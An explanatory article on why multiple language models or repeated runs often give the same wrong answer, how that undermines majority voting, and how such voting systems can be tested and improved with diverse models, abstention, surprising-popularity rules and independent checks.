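When two models both get a HELM question wrong, being from the same company raises the chance that their answers match by only 2.2 percentage points. Accuracy matters much more. Two models of average accuracy give the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions they both miss. The estimate rises to 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, and falls to 52% if both are one standard deviation less accurate. A designer who picks the best model from each of several companies may therefore get a panel whose remaining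 errors match unusually often.

An earlier paper, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024), compared 37 models on a test of over 12,000 questions, most with up to ten options. The median pair of models gave the same wrong answer so often that the result was 13 standard deviations above chance. A typical pair had about 4,600 questions that both models got wrong, so a match rate of only about 0.2 on those questions would be enough to produce that result. The excess over chance was certain, but it may have been much smaller than the one Kim and colleagues found.

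### A similarity score that mixes two kinds of overlap

Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Their measure is called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is how often two models give the same answer, right or wrong. Chance agreement is how often they would do so if they erred independently and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. The score is 1 if the models always agree, 0 if observed agreement equals chance agreement, and negative if observed agreement is lower.

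However, CAPA also depends on how often two models miss the same questions, so it isn't a coincidence rate. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right, which makes their chance agreement 65.3%. If they always miss the same questions but never choose the same wrong option, they agree 80% of the time and CAPA is 0.42. If they err independently but always choose the same wrong option when both are wrong, they agree 68% of the time and CAPA is only 0.08. The rising similarity that Goel and colleagues report could therefore come from models missing the same questions, their wrong answers matching, or both. Kim and colleagues' regression suggests that matching wrong answers explain at least part of the rise.

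Similar models also tend to accept each other's mistakes. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade free-text answers from 39 others without seeing the correct answers. Grades rose with the similarity between the grader and the model it graded, with an average correlation of 0.84, and some of the effect remained after they controlled for accuracy. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. An agent that checks another's work can therefore let through the same errors that a vote would miss.

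### Newer tests

In Ding's comparisons, models chose their shared wrong answers fairly consistently across samples. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong option, an average of about 85% of GPT-4.1's samples and 78% of the Claude model's had chosen it, both well above the 60% that the Six Sigma Agent requires. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 also matched more often than expected, but they had only 12 joint errors, so the difference could be due to chance.

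Manrique and colleagues found 87% agreement among failing models in a Colombian law test. If that figure is the share that picked the most popular wrong option, the coincidence rate is at least 0.76, and the effective number of wrong answers is at most 1.3 out of three.

The vote of all fifteen models failed on about 48 of the 305 questions, which was worse than the best single model. Only 27 questions had three or fewer models with the right answer, so in at least 21 of the failures, four or more models were right. Four votes out of fifteen would have won easily if the wrong votes had been scattered over many answers, but each question had only three wrong options, so some matching was unavoidable.

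In Kohli's study, nine models compared pairs of sentences, and each pair had two possible wrong labels. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, and on 29 of those they all gave the same wrong label. If each model had picked between the wrong labels at random, all nine would have matched on only about one in 250 such pairs. By the formula for correlated votes, the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. When all nine agreed on a label, it was wrong 9% of the time.

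The vote matched the best single model on that test, with 72.0% against 71.8%, but did worse on three others, by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. Coinciding errors are only part of the reason. Kohli identified the best model after seeing the results, as did Manrique and colleagues. Also, in an equal vote, several weaker models can overrule a stronger one. Chen saw this in votes among every possible group of three from fifteen models. On a set of hard questions, the vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member.

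Chen's largest comparison used 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, for which models write their own answers. Eighteen models all failed the same 5 of 63 programming problems. Chen counted failures but did not check whether the wrong answers matched.

### Repeated runs on a simple task

The best evidence for voting comes from repeated runs of one model on very simple steps. Meyerson and colleagues' system, MAKER, made a million Towers of Hanoi moves without error using only GPT-4.1 mini, a small, inexpensive model. Each run received the current position, the previous move and a fixed rule for finding the next move, and had to return the next move and the resulting position.

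Before the full attempt, they ran the model twice on the same random sample of 10,000 steps. No step went wrong in both runs. They took this as a sign that errors in different runs were sufficiently unrelated, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. They estimated an error rate on the order of one in a thousand for answers of ordinary length, or about ten errors per run. If the second run had a 20% chance of repeating each of the first run's ten errors, which is a substantial correlation, there would still be an 11% chance that it repeated none of them.

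The full attempt was a better test. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both be wrong on at most one or two of the million steps. The actual number was much higher when Meyerson and colleagues accepted answers of up to 2,048 tokens (word fragments), and higher still when they also repaired badly formatted answers with a program. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. In one of them, the model misread a position, found three legal moves where, by the rule, there should have been only one, and kept reconsidering until it reached the limit.

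MAKER therefore discarded malformed answers and any longer than 750 tokens, and drew new ones. This removed some of the excess double errors, but a few steps still had much higher error rates than the rest for no obvious reason. Most steps needed only three votes, but step 10,241 needed eighteen.

#### The step that took eighteen votes

The published answers to step 10,241 show how the model went wrong. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top. The middle peg held only disk 13, and the list for the right peg began with 14 and ended with 2. Disk 1 had moved on the previous step, so the rule called for the only legal move that didn't involve disk 1, which was to move disk 2 onto disk 13.

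Both published wrong answers came from reading the right peg's list from the wrong end. This made 14 seem to be the top disk, and both answers moved disk 13 onto it. Nothing in the reasoning exposed the mistake, because the misread position also seemed to allow exactly one legal move, as expected under the rule. The two answers then listed the new position differently, one with 13 at the start and the other with it at the end.

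MAKER counted the two wrong answers as different because their positions differed, although their moves were the same. This split the votes for a single mistake between two candidates, so the right answer could pull ahead more easily than if MAKER had compared only the moves. Here a larger output space made the errors differ because the model's original mistake led to a second choice on which its runs disagreed. When an agent copies the wrong total from an invoice, there is no second choice on which runs could differ.

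MAKER's errors were also rare to begin with, and its prompt supplied the method. On harder questions, the errors from repeated runs of one model can be much more alike. On one set of hard questions, Chen found an error correlation of 0.80 between samples of the best model, compared with 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy.

### Tempting wrong answers

On some questions, many models choose the same wrong answer, whoever built them. That answer may be an option close to the correct one, or a concrete option where the right answer is "none of the above". Kohli's models all tended to overuse the label "contradiction". It was the right label for only 16.5% of the items, but wrongly choosing it accounted for 51% of the errors on items that all nine models missed.

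How hard people find a question explains little about these traps. Kohli grouped the items by how much 100 people disagreed about them, then calculated how accurate a vote would be if the models kept the same error rates in each group but made their errors independently. That vote would have been right about 94% of the time, compared with 72% for the actual vote. Differences in human disagreement explained only 7% of the shortfall, or 14% with finer groups. Even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 independent votes.

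A model may keep giving the same wrong answer because of the options themselves. Bradley asked GPT-4o nine reading questions without their passages, 1,200 times each, with the options in random order. On three of them, the model chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. It still strongly favored certain options when Bradley removed the questions too.

Two models may give the same wrong answer because the question leads many models to it or because the two models are similar. To separate these causes, a study has to compare each pair with other models on the same question. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* runs each model five times per question and compares how often each pair matches with a baseline from the remaining models. If all the models choose the same wrong option, the baseline is high, so a match between two of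 them is little evidence that they are similar. This correction helps find related models, but it shouldn't be used to estimate the risk in voting, because a wrong answer that attracts every model is the one most likely to win.

### Shared training

Models with a common origin give the same wrong answer more often, as the two Llama models do, but common origin explains only part of the agreement. On the Hugging Face questions, when two unrelated models of average accuracy are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 40% of the time, which is 27 percentage points above chance. Sharing both a company and an architecture adds another 14 points.

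Other studies also find that coming from the same company is only weakly related to how similarly models answer. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was 0.44 for models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different companies. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Manrique and colleagues grouped models by how often they gave the same answer, right or wrong, and found that Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to a Gemini model than to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

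Gorbett and colleagues tested whether pairing models from different families prevents shared errors on true-or-false claims. They used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to judge which claims each model accepted as true. With one type of probe, pairing across families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share of false claims that both accepted rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

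Their explanation is that shared errors depend on error rates as well as correlation. Suppose each of two models wrongly accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both models would accept 4% of false claims, and a correlation of 0.36 raises this to 9.8%. If the second model comes from another family and the correlation is 0.26, the figure is 8.2%. But if that second model wrongly accepts 25% of false claims, the figure rises to 9.5%, so using a less accurate model can cancel most of the benefit of diversity.

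Similar training data is an obvious possible explanation for why models from different companies match, but none of these studies trained models on separate data to test it. *The One-Word Census* (2026) offers a clue from questions with no wrong answers. It asked 105 models from more than twenty developers to choose one answer from a large set of equally good ones. On one question, 95% of all answers were "oak". On a question about condiments, 91% of the answers other than "ketchup" were "mustard".

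The same study examined open models at several stages of training. Their answers moved most toward the common ones during supervised fine-tuning, when developers train a model on examples of good responses. This suggests that similar fine-tuning is one reason models give the same answers. Successive releases of GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen gave the common answers more often, while the fifth generation of Claude models gave them less often. A model that lacks the information to answer a question may default to a common answer, though the study did not test that.

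### A shared prompt

Agents in a vote usually read the same prompt, so anything misleading or missing in it affects them all. The lists in MAKER's prompt made it possible to mistake the bottom disk for the top one. Two of the ten hardest questions in the Colombian test referred to a government resolution that the prompt did not include and the models could not look up.

Kohli tested whether the wording of the prompt caused the shared errors. Rephrasing it, reversing the order of the labels and making the models' answers more random all left the average error correlation between 0.39 and 0.40. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46 and lowered the vote's accuracy from 72% to 69%. These results make it unlikely that one unlucky phrase was the cause. However, Kohli gave each new version to all nine models, so the test doesn't show what would happen if each model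 received a different version.

### Ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys

Models may also agree on an answer because it is right and the test is wrong. In Bradley's data, at least 36 of the 37 models agreed on the same "wrong" answer to seven questions. Six of those questions had either a wrong answer marked as correct or more than one correct option. Ding found a question whose listed answer was B, while all four models in the comparison chose D. Manrique and colleagues classed one of the ten hardest questions in the Colombian test as ambiguous and another as a matter of disputed legal doctrine. A third had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

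Mislabeled questions can make accurate models look more alike than they are. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 20 of which have a wrong answer marked as correct. Two weak models miss the same 300 of the other questions and give the same wrong answer on 40% of them. If both also give the true answer to the 20 mislabeled questions, those count as matching errors, and the measured coincidence rate is 44%. Two strong models that miss the same 30 of the other questions, and also match on 40% of them, would have a measured rate of 64% if they too gave the true answer to the mislabeled questions. Mislabeling could therefore account for some of the increase in matching errors that Kim and colleagues observed among more accurate models.

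Errors in the answer key don't account for all matching errors. Bradley found 160 questions that all 37 models missed, and most had a correct key. The share of models that chose the most popular wrong answer ranged from about 23%, the level expected by chance, to 100%. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on Dutch puzzles that ask for a word that fits three clues. It checked 532 answers that had been marked wrong and had each come up at least six times, and found that only three should have counted as correct.

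### From multiple choice to free answers

Most of these rates come from multiple-choice tests, while agents that read invoices or write programs produce their own answers. Without a list of options, wrong answers can vary more, but models also lose the chance to guess the right option.

Chen shows the second effect by asking the same 79 science questions with and without answer options. With options, every question had at least one model that answered it correctly. Without them, ten questions had none, and average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. Lucky guesses explain at least part of the difference. If twenty models each pick one of four options at random, there is a 99.7% chance that at least one is right. Multiple-choice tests can therefore understate how often no model knows the answer, even though they make matching errors more common.

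We can roughly estimate the first effect by assuming that when two models both err, they either fall for the same mistake or guess at random among the wrong options. To produce the observed rates, they would have to fall for the same mistake in 34% of joint errors on Hugging Face and 40% on HELM. If the number of possible answers were unlimited, random guesses would almost never match, so the coincidence rate would fall to between 0.34 and 0.40, which still corresponds to only about three effective wrong answers.

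The calculation assumes that models would make the same mistakes without seeing the options, which is uncertain. There are few direct measurements for free answers. In the Dutch puzzles, the models and human players gave 18,866 different wrong answers, hundreds of which came up repeatedly. Without a breakdown by puzzle and model, we can't calculate from these counts how often models gave the same wrong answer to the same puzzle.

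Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well applicants' résumés fit various jobs, and compared the ratings with those of human raters. The models tended to differ from the human raters in the same direction, with a correlation of about 0.65 between models from different companies. The human ratings were subjective, so some of these differences may be reasonable disagreements rather than errors.

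How often wrong answers still match when models aren't given options to choose from probably depends on where the tempting mistakes come from. Exam writers invent plausible wrong options, and a model that never sees them may not think of them. But if an invoice has a pre-tax figure printed just above the total, every agent that reads the page will see that tempting wrong answer.

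## How can shared wrong answers be detected and reduced?

The most reliable way to find shared wrong answers is to run the whole voting system on tasks with known right answers. Several remedies can make shared wrong answers rarer or stop them from winning. Each works against only some causes, so anyone who applies one should repeat the test.

### Testing a voting system

Suppose a company wants five agents to read invoice totals. It collects a sample of its own invoices, with odd layouts and poor scans in their usual proportions, and has people establish the right totals. It then runs all five agents on every invoice, saves their answers and the system's final output, and counts:

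- how often two or more agents are wrong on the same invoice;
- how often those agents give the same wrong total;
- how often the final output is wrong, and how often there is none.

How often agents err together and how often their wrong totals match both help explain why the system fails. Collecting more votes may solve the problem if agents often err together but report different totals, but it may only add support for the wrong total if they report the same one.

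The company can't calculate the failure rate of the final output from the other counts. The same error rates and pairwise correlations can produce different failure rates, as Chen's three-agent example showed, and the output also depends on how the system breaks ties, retries and groups answers. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) tested three language models that decide how bets on real events turned out. Each was right about 82% of the time. If they had erred independently, a majority of the three would have been right 91% of the time, but it was right only 82.93% of the time. When the DeepSeek model was wrong, the Llama model was also wrong 77% of the time.

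Human labeling is expensive, so statisticians have tried to estimate error rates from repeated judgments alone. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) checked two such methods against human labels. The method that treated repeated judgments as independent underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings, by a median of 0.31. The method that allowed for correlation did better but still underestimated the rate in 26 settings.

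The program that grades the answers also needs checking. Chen found that an early version of his grader misjudged one wordy model's accuracy by 26 percentage points. Althoubi (2026) noticed in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* that unreadable responses made one model appear to give 20 different answers to questions with four options.

The coincidence rate can rise even when a system gets more accurate. Althoubi used two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without writing out their reasoning first, and drew eight answers to each problem in both modes. He estimated the coincidence rate for each problem with Simpson's formula. With reasoning on, wrong answers matched more often in all ten comparisons, by a median of 13 percentage points. But the models also made fewer errors, and the share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell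 from 37% to 14%. Turning reasoning off to lower the coincidence rate might therefore have made the system worse.

### How many tests are enough?

If a system fails at rate p, it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when n is 3/p. So after n tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n (the *rule of three*). The table also gives the number of tests needed if one of them fails.

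| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed with no failure | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 100 per million | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 3.4 per million (Six Sigma) | 880,000 | 1.4 million |

Safety engineers use the same reasoning. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in 10,000 takes about 46,000 tests without a failure. They mention that the shutdown software for Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor went through this kind of test. They also advise treating a program as new after every repair and counting only the tests since then. For language models, a new model version or a new prompt would restart the count.

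Few companies will label 880,000 invoices, but one that labels 3,000 and finds no failures can claim a failure rate below one in a thousand, if the sample resembles its real work.

When some tests fail, a *Clopper–Pearson interval* gives the range of failure rates consistent with the number of failures. A 95% interval runs from the rate at which that many failures or more would occur 2.5% of the time to the rate at which that many or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time.

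Chen applies the interval to β, the share of tasks that every model gets wrong. All 67 of his models failed 17 of 330 mathematics problems, which gives an interval of 3.0% to 8.1%. At the lower end, any vote could be at most 97.0% accurate. The best single model was right 83.6% of the time, so combining models could add at most 13.4 percentage points. If even that gain would not justify the extra cost, the system is not worth building. The upper end is the better figure for planning, because voting may be unable to solve up to 8.1% of such problems.

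Chen found no questions that every model missed in a set of 130 multiple-choice science questions, but the true rate of such questions, β, could still be as high as 2.8%.

### Agents that find different things hard

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, separately written programs fail together more often than independence predicts because the same inputs are hard for all of them. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs written by different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own error rate on each task, θ_A for method A and θ_B for method B. Averaged over tasks,

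P(both wrong) = e_A × e_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same tasks tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if tasks that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, agents make errors together less often than independent agents would.

For example, suppose half of a company's invoices are faint scans and half are crowded tables. Agent A misreads 9% of the scans and 1% of the tables, and agent B does the reverse, so each is wrong 5% of the time. Two agents like A are both wrong on 0.41% of invoices, compared with 0.25% if their errors were independent. A and B are both wrong on only 0.09%.

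Littlewood and Miller looked for negative covariance in real data. They found a positive correlation in the programs from Knight and Leveson's experiment and a negative one in another experiment where researchers had planted the faults, according to a review by Littlewood and colleagues. The reviewers see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. The later comparison of programs written by people and by models is more encouraging, because some mixed pairs did better than they would if their failures were independent.

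Mixing methods helps even when the covariance is positive. A mixed pair errs together no more often than same-method pairs of the two methods do on average. This is useful when a system accepts an answer only if two agents agree and otherwise asks a person, because a wrong answer then gets through only if both agents err.

The guarantee doesn't extend to a majority vote among three agents. Suppose that 5% of invoices are faint, 5% are crowded and 5% are handwritten. Agent A fails on the faint and crowded ones, B on the crowded and handwritten ones, and C on the faint and handwritten ones, so each is wrong on 10% of invoices. If the two agents that fail on an invoice always give the same wrong total, a vote among A, B and C fails on all the difficult invoices, which are 15% of the total. A vote among three copies of A fails on only 10%.

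#### Mixing model families

The usual way to apply this idea to language models is to combine models from different companies. Chen compared votes among three samples of his best model with votes among three different models of similar accuracy. The mixed group was 2.7 percentage points more accurate on average and was ahead in all 60 splits of the data. On a mathematics test where the models' errors were more correlated, its advantage was 2.0 points, which could be due to chance.

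The models should be about equally good, but accuracy alone is a poor way to choose them because Kim and colleagues found matching errors among the most accurate ones.

Using different models can't compensate for poor shared information. The three models that judged bets came from three developers, and *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* attributes their joint errors mainly to search results that were ambiguous, incomplete or misleading. Aircraft designers address this problem by measuring speed or altitude with instruments that work on different physical principles. A company could have one agent read the invoice and another work out the total from the purchase order. Littlewood and colleagues warn that even this doesn't make errors independent, because the people who design the two channels can find the same cases difficult.

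### Changing the prompt or the answer format

Agents that read different versions of a prompt may not all make the same mistake. Software engineers have tried something similar by rerunning a failed program with a slightly altered input. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment by Ammann and Knight (1988) that did this with programs from the Knight–Leveson study. Depending on the fault, the program failed again between 0% and 99% of the time.

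Rewording should therefore help against mistakes that depend on a phrase or a borderline value, but hardly at all against a misunderstanding of the task. Results from language models are discouraging so far. Kohli's rewordings left the error correlation almost unchanged, although all nine models received the same new version each time. Sampling more randomly also had little effect. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) raised the temperature of five models from 0.7 to 1.0 in *Consensus is Not Verification*, and the most common answer changed in only 2.9% of cases.

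For multiple-choice questions, it makes more sense to show each agent the options in a different order and count votes by content. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave models 10,000 strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. Different models' choices were still correlated, by up to 0.35, even though the strings gave them no basis for choosing. If agents share a preference for the letter C, shuffling spreads the resulting votes across different answers, but it doesn't help when the content of a wrong option attracts them.

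#### Removing the options

Leaving out multiple-choice options removes the wrong answers the examiner suggested. In Althoubi's tests, two wrong answers from the same model matched between 59% and 77% of the time on multiple-choice questions, and between 10% and 59% of the time on mathematics problems without options. The questions also differed, so the gap isn't purely an effect of the options.

Free-form wrong answers can still coincide often. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues sampled 200 answers to each of 128 competition problems from the MATH dataset and looked at the problems on which a model's most common answer was wrong. That answer made up between 65% and 87% of the model's wrong answers. These figures overstate how concentrated wrong answers usually are, because they cover only problems on which a wrong answer was the most common. But when several models missed the same MATH problem,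 they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time.

Removing the answer options also makes questions harder. In Chen's comparison of the two formats, even the best model's accuracy fell from 91% to 77%. Free answers are therefore worth trying when the options cause the shared mistake, and the test should compare the final failure rates of both formats.

#### Discarding suspicious answers

A system can also discard malformed or unusually long answers and draw new ones, as MAKER did, on the theory that a model whose reasoning has gone wrong tends to write too much or break the required format. Althoubi's data support this for mathematics. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one is shorter between 76% and 97% of the time, depending on the model and test. On multiple-choice questions, it is shorter only 52% to 80% of the time.

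For all eight models, length was also a poorer guide on other tests than on the mathematics test used for fitting. The cut-off should therefore come from tests on the task the agents will perform. No cut-off will detect an agent that copies the figure before tax, because that answer is as short and tidy as the right one.

### Asking for a wider margin, or for no answer

A system can refuse to answer unless one answer is well ahead. Suppose that each agent has a 60% chance of wrongly reporting the pre-tax figure on an invoice with an odd layout. That figure gets at least three of five votes 68% of the time, but all five only 8% of the time. Requiring all five to agree would stop most of these errors. But if the layout misleads each agent 95% of the time, all five agree on the wrong figure 77% of the time.

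Requiring unanimity also means more manual checking. On ordinary invoices that each agent reads correctly 95% of the time, all five are right only 77% of the time, so a person would have to check the other 23%. A test should therefore report both how many tasks the system answers and how many of those answers are wrong.

Individual agents can abstain too. Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, analyzes agents that estimate their own reliability from practice tasks with feedback, and vote only if they are confident enough that they are right more than half of the time. For example, an agent that starts with no opinion about its reliability and gets three of five practice tasks right can be 66% confident that it is right more than half of the time. It would vote if the required confidence were 50% and abstain if it were 75%. Karge extends Condorcet's theorem by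 proving that, under certain conditions, the probability that the majority of such a group is right approaches certainty as the group grows.

The proof assumes two alternatives and independent errors, and Karge's only tests were simulations. The filter removes agents that perform poorly in general, but an agent that is right 95% of the time will still vote on an invoice that misleads every agent, because its estimated accuracy is an average across tasks.

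A signal of confidence in each answer would help, but the available ones add little. Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting votes by confidence, including the probability a model gives its answer, on eight models and five tests. None of the 280 combinations was reliably better than a plain vote. The weighted vote picked the same answer as the plain vote 98.5% of the time, and when the two differed, the weighted vote was right 56% of the time.

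### Rules that can overrule the majority

Sometimes a minority knows the right answer and also knows that most people will get it wrong. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, use this to find the right answer without labeled examples. They ask people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then choose the answer that is more popular than predicted.

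The standard example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. It isn't (Harrisburg is), but many people think so. Suppose that 80% say yes and expect 95% of people to agree with them. The other 20% say no, but they know the mistake is common and expect 80% to say yes. The average prediction for yes is

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%

In the actual vote, 80% say yes and 20% say no. Since only 8% were predicted to say no, "no" is the "surprisingly popular" answer and wins.

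MIT News reports that the "surprisingly popular" rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote when people answered questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin diagnoses and art prices. The rule needs some voters who know the right answer and expect others not to. If all five agents copy the pre-tax figure from an invoice, the right total gets no votes, so the rule can't choose it.

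#### An adaptation to language models

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Majority Voting* that the Surprising Popularity rule suits people better than language models, because they expect the models to share fewer misconceptions. To get the rule's predictions from data, they have several models answer many questions, whose right answers need not be known, and calculate how often each answer from one model occurs with each answer from another. The original rule uses these frequencies to predict each agent's vote from the other agents' votes. *Inverse Surprising Popularity* predicts it from the answers the other agents did not give.

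In their example, two agents are always right and two guess between two answers. When both guessers are wrong, the vote is tied at two each. Because the reliable agents agree on every question, the original rule predicts more than two votes for their answer and rejects it for falling short. The inverse rule predicts how many votes that answer would get if the others had answered differently. That prediction is 1.67, so the answer wins with its two votes. Over all questions, the inverse rule is always right, a majority vote with random tie-breaks is right 87.5% of the time, and the original rule is right 75% of the time.

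In tests with four models, the inverse rule beat majority voting by about 0.5 to 1 percentage points. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, it was right 90.0% of the time, compared with 89.3% for majority voting and 91.0% for the best single model. Ai and colleagues also prove that the right answer has a larger average lead under the inverse rule than under majority voting, but this doesn't guarantee that the right answer wins more often.

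The proof assumes that, on any given question, agents err independently and are equally likely to give each wrong answer. The rule can fail when agents share mistakes, because it rewards them for agreeing. Suppose four agents choose between two answers. Two are copies of each other and are right 60% of the time. The other two err independently and are each right 90% of the time. When the copies give one answer and the better agents give the other, the better agents are right 98% of the time, but the inverse rule, by its published formula, picks the copies' answer.

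#### A test on harder questions

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested the original rule on yes-or-no questions. They took 25 answers from each of five models and asked the models to predict how other models would vote. They compared the rule with majority voting and with three rules that weigh answers by stated confidence or predicted popularity. No rule was consistently better than a single answer. On questions about events after the models' training, every rule did about as well as a coin toss. The models predicted each other's votes well, but this didn't help identify the correct answers.

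The strongest result came from 35 expert-level questions in a test called Humanity's Last Exam, where choosing the *opposite* of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. This is not evidence about the rule itself, because the models usually got these questions wrong. Majority votes within single models were right on only 9% to 29% of them, so reversing the majority would have worked about as well. On the other tests, choosing the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer did no better than chance.

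This reversal differs from Ai and colleagues' inverse rule, which Denisov-Blanch and colleagues did not test. Their results are compatible. Ai and colleagues found small gains on tests where the models were mostly right, and Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found no gains that lasted across tests, including one where most models shared the wrong answer. The main reason to want a rule that overrules the majority is to correct shared mistakes, and there is no good evidence yet that either procedure does this in language models.

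### Checking answers without another vote

A check that doesn't rely on the agents' opinions can reject a wrong answer no matter how many agents give it. For example, a short program can add up an invoice's line items and tax and compare the sum with the reported total. The pre-tax figure fails this check even if all five agents report it. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues similarly recommend looking up sources, running code or asking people.

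Where no such check exists, a model can compare the agents' reasoning. Yang and colleagues built a system that finds the step where the agents' reasoning diverges and has a model judge only the competing steps. It was 3.2 percentage points more accurate than majority voting, averaged over four tests and four ways of organizing the agents. On grade-school mathematics, it recovered the right answer in 65% of the cases where the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right. Asking a model to judge the complete answers was, on average, no better than majority voting.

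The models in these experiments were small and are now old, so the figures may not apply to current models. The method also examines only the steps where the agents' arguments differ, so it can't detect a mistake that all the agents make at the same step.

For any safeguard, Littlewood and colleagues ask how likely it is to fail on the same cases as the thing it guards. The formula for two methods applies here, with the checker as method B. A program might check an invoice's total by adding up the line items. If the same agents read both the line items and the total, a blurred digit can distort both in the same way, and the sum will match the wrong total.
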